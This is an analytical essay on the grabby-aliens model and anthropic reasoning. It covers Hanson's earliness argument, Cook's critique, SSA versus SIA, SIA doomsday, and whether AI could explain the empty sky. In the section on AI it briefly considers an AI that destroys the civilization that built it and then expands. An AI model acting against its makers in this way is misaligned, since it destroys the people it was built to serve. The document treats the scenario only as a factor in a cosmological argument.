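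Olson's formula then gives the share of grabby civilizations that arise under an empty sky. With n = 6, the share is about 76% if they expand at 90% of light speed, 48% at three quarters, 17% at half and 6% at a third. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. The evidence against half of light speed is modest, because an empty sky is only four or five times more likely at 90% than at half. The evidence against a tenth of light speed is much stronger, because the share there is only about 0.3%.

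All this assumes that we would notice an altered region, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions. If the changes are too subtle to see, our sky provides no evidence about how fast civilizations expand. Hanson and colleagues suggest that astronomers could then look for the long circular borders of these regions.

### Early but not first

From these estimates, Hanson and colleagues calculate that grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they should meet another grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If our descendants stay home, the wait is about twice as long, because only one side is travelling.

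The 40 to 50% figure is an average with a wide spread. With n = 6, the middle half of grabby civilizations arise when others hold between 17% and 68% of space. If they also expand at half the speed of light, a quarter of them have arisen by 15.2 Gyr after the Big Bang and three quarters by 21.2 Gyr. At 13.8 Gyr we would be in the first quarter, partly because at that expansion speed the civilizations that see an empty sky are mostly early ones.

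We would still have many predecessors. At the galaxy density that Hanson and colleagues use, the observable universe contains about 850 billion galaxies. Even if each grabby civilization ends up with 30 million of them, about 28,000 civilizations would fit, and at least a few hundred would have started before us. The model therefore supports the weak form of the firstborn hypothesis and contradicts the strict form for the observable universe, although we could easily be the first in our own galaxy.

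The model is discouraging for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) in the Milky Way. Suppose each grabby civilization ends up with 10 million average galaxies. The Milky Way has so many stars that it counts as about 1,000 average galaxies, so it has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a grabby civilization. We would expect one quiet civilization in the Milky Way's entire past only if there were about 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one.

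The simulations by Hanson and colleagues give similar results. With n = 6, they put the required ratios at:

| To expect one quiet civilization | Quiet civilizations needed per grabby one |
|---|---|
| active somewhere on our past light cone | over 1,000 |
| at any time in our galaxy's past | over 10,000 |
| active in our galaxy now | over 10 million |

The first and last rows assume that quiet civilizations last a million years. If they last only 10,000 years, the last ratio rises to over a billion. Anyone who thinks a civilization like ours has a fair chance of becoming grabby should therefore expect no neighbours in the galaxy.

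*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that the grabby view favours searching very distant regions over nearby ones, the reverse of the usual strategy. Olson calculated that in scenarios where we should expect to see an expanding civilization, the nearest would typically cover about 1% of the sky, give or take a factor of ten. Finding it would probably mean studying galaxies around a billion light years away. However, *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (Olson, 2018) describes conditions under which no such civilization is visible beyond the Milky Way, even though they already fill a substantial part of the universe.

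### Does our date point to a deadline?

Hanson and colleagues fitted a model in which grabby civilizations exist. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), Tristan Cook asked how likely such civilizations are to exist at all. Cook let eight quantities vary, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the maximum habitable lifetime, the speed of expansion and the share of civilizations that become grabby. For each combination, Cook calculated what fraction of civilizations arising in empty space resemble ours, meaning that they appear 13.8 Gyr after the Big Bang, on a planet that has been habitable for about 4.5 Gyr and will remain so for another 1 Gyr, and see no grabby civilizations. Under SSA, a combination gains weight in proportion to that fraction.

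Under Cook's "balanced" prior, the odds are about even that a volume the size of the observable universe produces fewer than one civilization on average. After the update, the probability under SSA that we are alone in the observable universe is 85%. It is 64% with a prior that favours fewer hard steps and 92% with one that favours more.

A deadline set by expanding civilizations is only one way to make us typical. Short habitable lifetimes or few hard steps would also make it less strange that we live on a short-lived planet, and neither requires aliens.

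Cook also objects that Hanson and colleagues switch reference classes. They compare us with civilizations on planets that are habitable for about as long as Earth when they use Earth's remaining 1.1 Gyr to estimate the number of hard steps, but with civilizations on all planets when they calculate how early we are. If we use the narrow class throughout, three to eight hard steps fit well, but we are not especially early, because star formation is fading and all civilizations on such planets will appear within about 50 Gyr. If we use the wide class throughout and allow very long-lived planets, our presence on a short-lived one favours a single hard step. Our timing therefore doesn't support combining many hard steps with very long-lived planets, and we look extraordinarily early only under that combination.

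Hanson's reply, *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022), attributes the result to Cook's priors. The three priors for the number of hard steps have medians of 0, 1 and 3, and the median for the maximum lifetime is about 10 Gyr. Hanson argues that an analysis that gives so little weight to high values of both cannot show whether those values are compatible. Cook's estimates also leave out much of the evidence that has led others to infer more hard steps.

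Second, Hanson argues that Cook's result largely repeats the original argument. Without a deadline, we have to assume few steps or short planetary lifetimes to explain our early date, which is why a deadline is a rival explanation. Once grabby civilizations fill space, a planet that could have lasted trillions of years loses most of that time, which Hanson says cancels its advantage over Earth.

Cook answered that the advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear. Suppose planets have been habitable since 5 Gyr after the Big Bang and the deadline comes at 20 Gyr. A long-lived planet then has up to 15 Gyr, compared with about 5 Gyr for Earth. With six hard steps, it is 3⁶ = 729 times as likely as Earth to produce a civilization. Even if the deadline is only 1 Gyr from now, it is still about 2⁶ = 64 times as likely. The advantage disappears only if the other planets became habitable at about the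 same time as Earth, and the later work on gamma-ray bursts makes such a late start less plausible. Cook's argument is stronger on this point, though Cook also conceded that the difficulty of particular evolutionary steps is a reason to expect more hard steps than the priors allowed.

Cook's paper includes two checks with longer lifetimes. In the first, the prior for the maximum lifetime has a median of 500 Gyr, with only a 0.3% chance that the maximum is below 10 Gyr. Under SSA, that chance rises to 55%, and the credence that we are alone is 58%. Hanson objects that this check keeps the low prior for hard steps.

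The second check avoids both of Hanson's complaints by excluding all maximum lifetimes below 30 Gyr and treating every number of hard steps from 1 to 30 as equally likely. SSA then gives 59% credence to our being alone, or 40% if we use only the fact that we are not inside a grabby civilization's territory, without assuming that we would see one from afar. These figures favour a deadline more than they may appear to, because the same priors allow the average hard step to take up to 10⁴⁰ Gyr, which makes an almost empty universe likely from the start. Cook accepts that SSA supports the existence of grabby civilizations when lifetimes are this long.

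Hanson and colleagues therefore make a good argument that SSA favours a deadline if there are many hard steps and planets of small stars can host advanced life. Cook shows that the date we appeared is poor evidence for these conditions, because it fits few hard steps or short lifetimes at least as well. Learning whether red dwarf planets are habitable would do more to settle the question than further analysis of our date.

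### Civilizations or observers?

The calculations so far count each civilization once, whatever its population. But SSA is usually applied to observers, and a grabby civilization could contain far more observers than a single-planet civilization. In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) objects that, by Hanson's own reasoning, if it is surprising that we don't live around a red dwarf, it should be at least as surprising that we don't belong to a grabby civilization.

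Suppose only one civilization in 1,000 becomes grabby and fills a million galaxies, and each galaxy supports only as many people as ever live in a civilization that stays on its planet. Members of grabby civilizations would still outnumber everyone else by about 1,000 to 1. We would then be very unusual, although the hypothesis was supposed to make us typical.

One response is to count only civilizations that have not yet expanded, as Olson does explicitly. Barta replies that if we can exclude grabby observers because we know we aren't among them, we can exclude observers around red dwarfs for the same reason, and then we are no longer surprisingly early. Another possibility is that grabby civilizations contain hardly any observers, perhaps because they expand using unconscious machines. Barta finds this hard to believe, since even a tiny population density would add up to an enormous number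 of observers over so much space.

Cook repeated the calculation including observers in grabby civilizations, assuming that they far outnumber other observers and that none of them are simulations of people like us. With the balanced prior, the credence that we are alone rises only from 85% to 89%. The change matters more to Hanson's argument, which depends on a reference class that includes future civilizations around red dwarfs but excludes the inhabitants of grabby ones. That choice is reasonable if the question is when civilizations arise, but SSA does not require it.

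## What does our early date imply for human survival and AI-driven expansion?

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we don't have to choose between counting civilizations and counting the inhabitants of grabby ones, because only observers with evidence like ours add weight to a hypothesis. In the Center on Long-Term Risk study, Cook's balanced prior leads to 85% credence that we are alone in the observable universe under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), but less than 0.1% under SIA. Cook's other two priors also give less than 0.1% under SIA, whether or not red dwarf planets are habitable. As Cook notes, Lukas Finnveden had already found in 2019 that SIA supports the existence of expanding civilizations.

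This is because SIA gives more weight to worlds with more civilizations like ours, so it favours a universe about as crowded as it can be while still leaving room for such civilizations to arise. Cook drew a million worlds at random. In the one that made our observations most likely, about 7,000 grabby civilizations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, and they already control 22% of it. Their light would typically first reach Earth about 1.5 billion years from now. In that world, as in Hanson's model, the strict form of the firstborn hypothesis would be false for the observable universe.

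A standard objection to SIA is that it produces this confidence without any observation of another civilization. Lacki (2023), in *The Noonday argument*, describes the "presumptuous philosopher" problem, in which SIA can give odds of 10^100 to 1 in favour of a theory with many observers before anyone has looked for evidence. In models of expansion, the limited room puts a bound on the odds, but they still become very large.

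### A universe partly full

These results don't depend on hard steps, because Kipping assumes only that each galaxy has a constant chance per unit time of launching self-spreading machines that make the regions they reach unfit for new observers. If the machines spread at close to the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. At a tenth of that speed, it would take one launch per million galaxies. Only a narrow range of launch rates would leave the universe about half full, since ten times as many launches would make it 99.9% full.

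Let kλ be the expected number of waves to have reached a given galaxy by today. The share of galaxies still free is then e^(−kλ). If observers like us arise in proportion to λ, but only in free galaxies, their number is

N ∝ λ e^(−kλ).

The slope of this curve is proportional to (1 − kλ) e^(−kλ), so the curve peaks at kλ = 1, where 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, of the universe is full. It is lower on either side of the peak because civilizations are too rare with fewer launches and have too little room with more.

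The weight peaks at 63%, but this is not a precise estimate. If every order of magnitude of λ is equally likely beforehand, SIA makes every level of filling from 0 to 100% equally probable. That is still a large change from the prior. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, Kipping and Lewis argued that a partly occupied universe looks fine-tuned, because most possible rates leave it either almost empty or almost full. SIA removes much of this problem, since neither extreme contains many observers like us.

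Kipping calls the calculation heuristic, and it leaves out the decline of star formation. It also assumes that a fixed share of civilizations launch machines, which ties the number of observers to the number of launches. If that share can vary, SIA has a bleaker implication.

### The Great Filter and "SIA doomsday"

The Great Filter is the barrier between dead matter and civilizations that expand through space, and some or all of it may still be ahead of us. *The Great Filter* distinguishes an early filter, which comes before our stage, from a late one, which comes after it. In *Beware future filters* (2010), Hanson calculates that if even 10% of the filter, measured on a logarithmic scale, is ahead of us, we have less than a 1% chance of starting a visible wave of colonization. For example, if a star's chance of producing such a wave is 1 in 10^20, a tenth of the filter is two of those 20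 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100.

Grace (2010) gives the philosophical argument for a late filter in *SIA doomsday*. Grace compares three possible worlds. In the first, life almost never begins; in the second, life almost never becomes intelligent; and in the third, civilizations are common but almost never expand. The sky looks equally empty in all three, but only the third has many civilizations at our stage, so SIA favours it. Hanson accepted the argument in *Very Bad News*, where he drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and became more eager to improve refuges.

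Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, put the argument into a model of expanding civilizations. Let γ be the rate at which civilizations like ours appear, q the share that go on to expand, and v their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The number that appear at our date in free space is proportional to

γ exp(−γ q v³ s),

where s depends on the history of planet formation and the volume that light could have crossed. Since γ is extremely uncertain, they treat each order of magnitude as equally likely, which means a prior proportional to 1/γ. Summing over all values of γ then gives

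∫ γ exp(−γ q v³ s) (1/γ) dγ = 1/(q v³ s).

SIA therefore divides the prior probability of each q by q, and that of each v by v³.

Suppose the share of civilizations that expand is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Space has room for a limited number of expanding civilizations. Each of them comes with 99 that fail to expand if the share is 1%, but only one if it is 50%. SIA therefore weights the two possibilities 100 to 2, favouring 1% by 50 to 1. If we are a typical case, our own chance of expanding drops from an average of 25.5% to about 2%.

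*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on time, and we know roughly how old the universe is. If civilizations have only just become possible, as the firstborn hypothesis claims, an empty sky is no evidence of a filter ahead. This is a good objection to a version of the argument that ignores dates, but Olson and Ord's model includes our date, which affects only s. Since s is the same for every q and v, it cancels out, and the conclusion still follows even if civilizations have only just become possible.

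The wide prior for γ matters more, because the result requires that civilizations like ours could be either extremely rare or common enough to fill space. If we learned that they are so rare that most of space would be empty even if all of them expanded, a low q would free up hardly any room, and SIA would give no reason to favor it. Strong evidence for many very hard steps would therefore weaken the doomsday argument, although it would also make it more likely that we are alone.

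### Failure to expand is not the same as extinction

A low q means only that few civilizations expand. They may die out, but they may also choose to stay at home or find travel between galaxies impractical. Olson and Ord show that these harmless causes cannot account for all the bad news, at least if the causes are independent and every civilization faces them. If q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of expanding after surviving, SIA divides the prior for each chance by its own value, which gives more weight to low values of both.

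How far we should revise our estimates of survival and expansion depends on our priors. Suppose we think it equally likely that civilizations have a 50% or a 90% chance of surviving, and equally likely that survivors have a 1% or a 50% chance of expanding. SIA favours the lower figure for survival by only 1.8 to 1, which reduces the average from 70% to about 64%, but it favours the lower figure for expansion by 50 to 1. Anyone who is fairly sure that civilizations survive, but very unsure whether they expand, should therefore mostly conclude that they rarely expand.

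Olson and Ord propose a test based on speed. Suppose we initially think the fastest practical expansion speed is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light. Dividing each probability by v³ makes the slower speed 729 times as likely as the faster one. They therefore predict that projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims to send a small probe at 20% of the speed of light, will run into unforeseen difficulties. Discovering that much faster travel is practical would discredit both their prediction and the pessimism about survival.

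However, this test weakens as surveys improve and still find nothing. Slow expansion leaves many civilizations visible before they arrive, so an empty sky counts against it. In Olson and Ord's model, the odds favouring slow expansion fall from 729 to 1 to about 7.5 to 1 if a survey finds nothing when it would have caught a tenth of the expanding civilizations whose light has reached us. A perfect survey that found nothing would cancel the effect on speed entirely. Olson and Ord leave open how many such civilizations existing data would have revealed. No survey result changes the update on q, because what we see depends on γ multiplied by q, and a low q with a high γ looks the same as a high q with a low γ. Only our own successful expansion would reverse that update, and by then it would be too late to guide us.

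*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises a different objection, that SIA mainly favours our being in a simulation if expanding civilizations create many simulated people in situations like ours. In Cook's formulas, if each expanding civilization runs a fixed number of simulations, the number of observers like us is multiplied by q. This cancels the division by q and removes the preference for 1% over 50%. But this is limited comfort, since our simulated world might not last long.

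Rules other than SIA can also lead to pessimism. *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) reproduces the abstract of Grace's thesis, which compared three rules. Two always raise the estimated risk of human extinction, while the effect of SSA depends on the model's parameters. Since at most one of the rules can be correct, their agreement doesn't count as several independent pieces of evidence.

### Are technological species short-lived?

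A more direct argument for a short future starts from how young we are as a technological species. Whitmire (2017), in *Implication of our technological species being first and early*, assumes that we are typical of all technological species that exist now. We are the first such species on Earth, and we have had electronic devices and the power to affect the planet for only about 100 years. If we are typical in both respects, most technological species are the first on their planet and go extinct soon after they develop technology.

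Whitmire concludes from the first observation that they also take their biosphere with them. Land animals appeared about 360 million years ago, early primates about 60 million years ago, and Earth should remain fit for land animals for another 1.3 billion years. That allows between 4.6 and 23 periods long enough for a technological species to evolve. If extinct species left their biospheres intact, ours would have had only a 1 in N chance of being the first of N. If extinction usually destroys the biosphere as well, every technological species is the first. Starting from even odds, the probability of the destructive hypothesis is

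P = N/(N + 1),

or 82% for N = 4.6 and 96% for N = 23.

But we would also be first if technological species were unlikely to evolve. Whitmire dismisses this because we would then expect to appear near the end of Earth's habitable period for land animals. That expectation is reasonable if several hard steps remained after animals reached land, but Whitmire's calculation leaves out the possibility that only one did. That step would have been almost equally likely to happen at any time in the period, and we would have had about a 22% chance of appearing as early as we did.

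The estimate of a short lifetime is based on our age as a technological species, about 100 years. If the ages of existing technological species roughly follow a bell curve around 100 years, hardly any are more than about 500 years old. If the ages are spread evenly, the maximum can reach 4,000 years before we fall outside the middle 95%. One objection is that any species would first ask this question when it was young, however long it was going to last. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Implication of our technological species being first and early* (2018), Whitmire answers that the objection narrows the reference class to young species, among which we are typical by definition. The wider class gives a more interesting but less certain answer. His reply shows that the objection doesn't prove long survival, but it gives no independent reason to choose the wider class.

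Whitmire also allows for a few very long-lived exceptions, with 99% of species lasting 100 years and 1% lasting a billion. At any given time, nearly all existing species would then belong to the long-lived 1%, and only about one in 100,000 would be as young as ours, which fits badly with the assumption that we are typical. The argument therefore has to rule out even rare long-lived species, a much stronger claim than saying that most species die young.

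This argument fails under SIA. A world where species last a billion years has as many young species as one where they last a century, provided that the old ones don't take up the space where others would arise. SIA therefore doesn't lower the probability that species survive for a long time, but it does lower the probability that they expand.

Other critics reject the assumption of typicality. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, argue that being typical in time has no clear meaning without a narrower context, such as the lifetime of the Sun. Lacki argues that if we penalize every theory that implies many observers unlike us, we will favour a world in which only one person exists. The penalties can also become so large that if astronomers reported a galaxy-spanning society, we would have to conclude that the astronomers had faked the data. Lacki concludes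 that observations of ourselves cannot constrain other civilizations in this way. This is a strong objection to SSA with a very broad reference class, though narrower classes avoid the most extreme results.

### Can AI explain the empty sky?

Whitmire includes only biological species in his reference class, arguing that we would be atypical if most members were machines. A species could therefore drop out of the class because machines had replaced it, and those machines might produce a lot of detectable activity.

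*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev, reviews two ways AI might stop expansion. Michael Garrett has proposed that rapid AI development destroys or destabilizes civilizations before they are secure on more than one planet. Sergey Popov has suggested that civilizations will hand complex decisions to AI, which may reject galactic expansion if the main motives for it are prestige and romance.

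An AI takeover does not by itself explain an empty sky because, as Cook points out, an AI could destroy the civilization that built it and then become a grabby civilization itself. The takeover would prevent expansion only if the AI also stayed near home or did not last. Popov's explanation requires nearly every civilization to decide against expansion, since one exception could fill a large region.

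The SIA update lowers the probability that humans expand from Earth and the probability that AI replaces us and expands by the same factor, because both kinds of expansion take up space where observers like us could have arisen. It raises the probability that nothing expands from Earth, which could result from an AI disaster that leaves no lasting successor, another kind of disaster, or humanity living peacefully at home. SIA doomsday is therefore not an argument that AI is likely to take over and spread.

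### Quiet expansion

Ivliev offers a different reason why AI might leave the sky looking empty. Once a civilization can run and extend industry beyond its home planet with little biological involvement, which he guesses is 50 to 200 years away for us, expansion would take little energy. Accelerating a 10 kg probe to 1% of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10^13 joules, or nine hours of the sunlight falling on a square kilometre in space near Earth. At that speed, the probe could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 systems Ivliev counts within 100 light years, and the probes could build a few copies of themselves from local materials.

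Ivliev expects at least some civilizations to send out self-copying probes, because copies of their knowledge and biology elsewhere would survive a disaster at home. Such backups are worthwhile if pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy the civilization without them, V is the value it places on survival, and c is the cost of the backups in the same units as V. He argues that c is tiny. The probes would not need to enclose stars or use most of a galaxy's energy. They would be hard to see because they would limit their copying, use little power and avoid harming living planets.

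This weakens the inference from an empty sky, but it does less to explain why we have found nothing nearby. Ivliev says an old civilization within reach should have left at least some probes in or near the solar system, and concludes there probably wasn't one. But he notes that searches for small artifacts remain underdeveloped, so for now our failure to find any is weaker evidence than the absence of a visible galactic empire.

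Quiet expansion would also undermine SIA doomsday. Olson and Ord's penalty on q applies because expansion prevents civilizations like ours from arising. If the probes leave living planets alone, new civilizations can still arise, and a high q no longer reduces the number of observers like us. If we would probably have overlooked the probes, SIA would then favour a galaxy with many quiet neighbours, contrary to Ivliev's conclusion. If a thorough search of the Moon and asteroids found no probes, that would count against this possibility.

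### What is at stake for decisions

Human extinction would be equally harmful to people alive today whether or not other civilizations exist, but other civilizations could change how much value is lost in distant space. If SIA is right about them, Cook finds that they would take most of the volume ours could have reached if no grabby civilization emerges from Earth. If they took 90% of it and created 80% as much value there, by our standards, as our descendants would have, our absence would cost 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% of the value of our expansion. The loss would be 100% if they created nothing we value, and more if they created things we consider terrible. If we are alone, as Cook's SSA results suggest, the loss would also be 100%.

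SIA doomsday implies that we will probably never reach the distant future, but it need not make someone care less about that future if they value outcomes in proportion to the space our descendants settle. In the earlier example, SIA makes the 1% case 50 times as likely as the 50% case, but our chance of expanding is 50 times smaller in the 1% case. These effects cancel out, so both cases contribute equally to the expected result.

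Cook gets the same cancellation without relying on SIA, by asking how we should act if everyone in exactly our position makes the same choice. On this approach, people who want to maximize total welfare should act as if other grabby civilizations almost certainly exist, a finding Cook also credits to Finnveden. People who care about average welfare should usually act as if there are none, though large gains from trade with other civilizations could change that. What we should do therefore depends on our ethics as well as on how we reason about our existence.

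Cook thinks these results matter most for the design of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Humanity may hand control of the future to an AGI, deliberately or by accident, and its values, decision-making and commitments may be locked in. AI would presumably control other grabby civilizations too. Work on AGI design now could therefore reduce the chance of a destructive conflict when the civilizations eventually meet.

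We have little reason to rush the expansion itself to claim space. If we expand at half the speed of light, a 100-year delay shrinks the volume we could reach by only about two millionths of one percent. The absolute loss could still be enormous, because stars burn out in the meantime. Cook cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that each second of delay loses at least 10^14 potential human lives.

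Cook also gives reasons to doubt that any of this should guide action now. We will probably not see another grabby civilization for hundreds of millions of years, and by then our successors should understand the subject far better than we do. Our present actions may also have no lasting influence. A future AI that can revise its commitments can wait for better evidence about whom it will meet, so the case for acting now is strongest for commitments it could not later undo.
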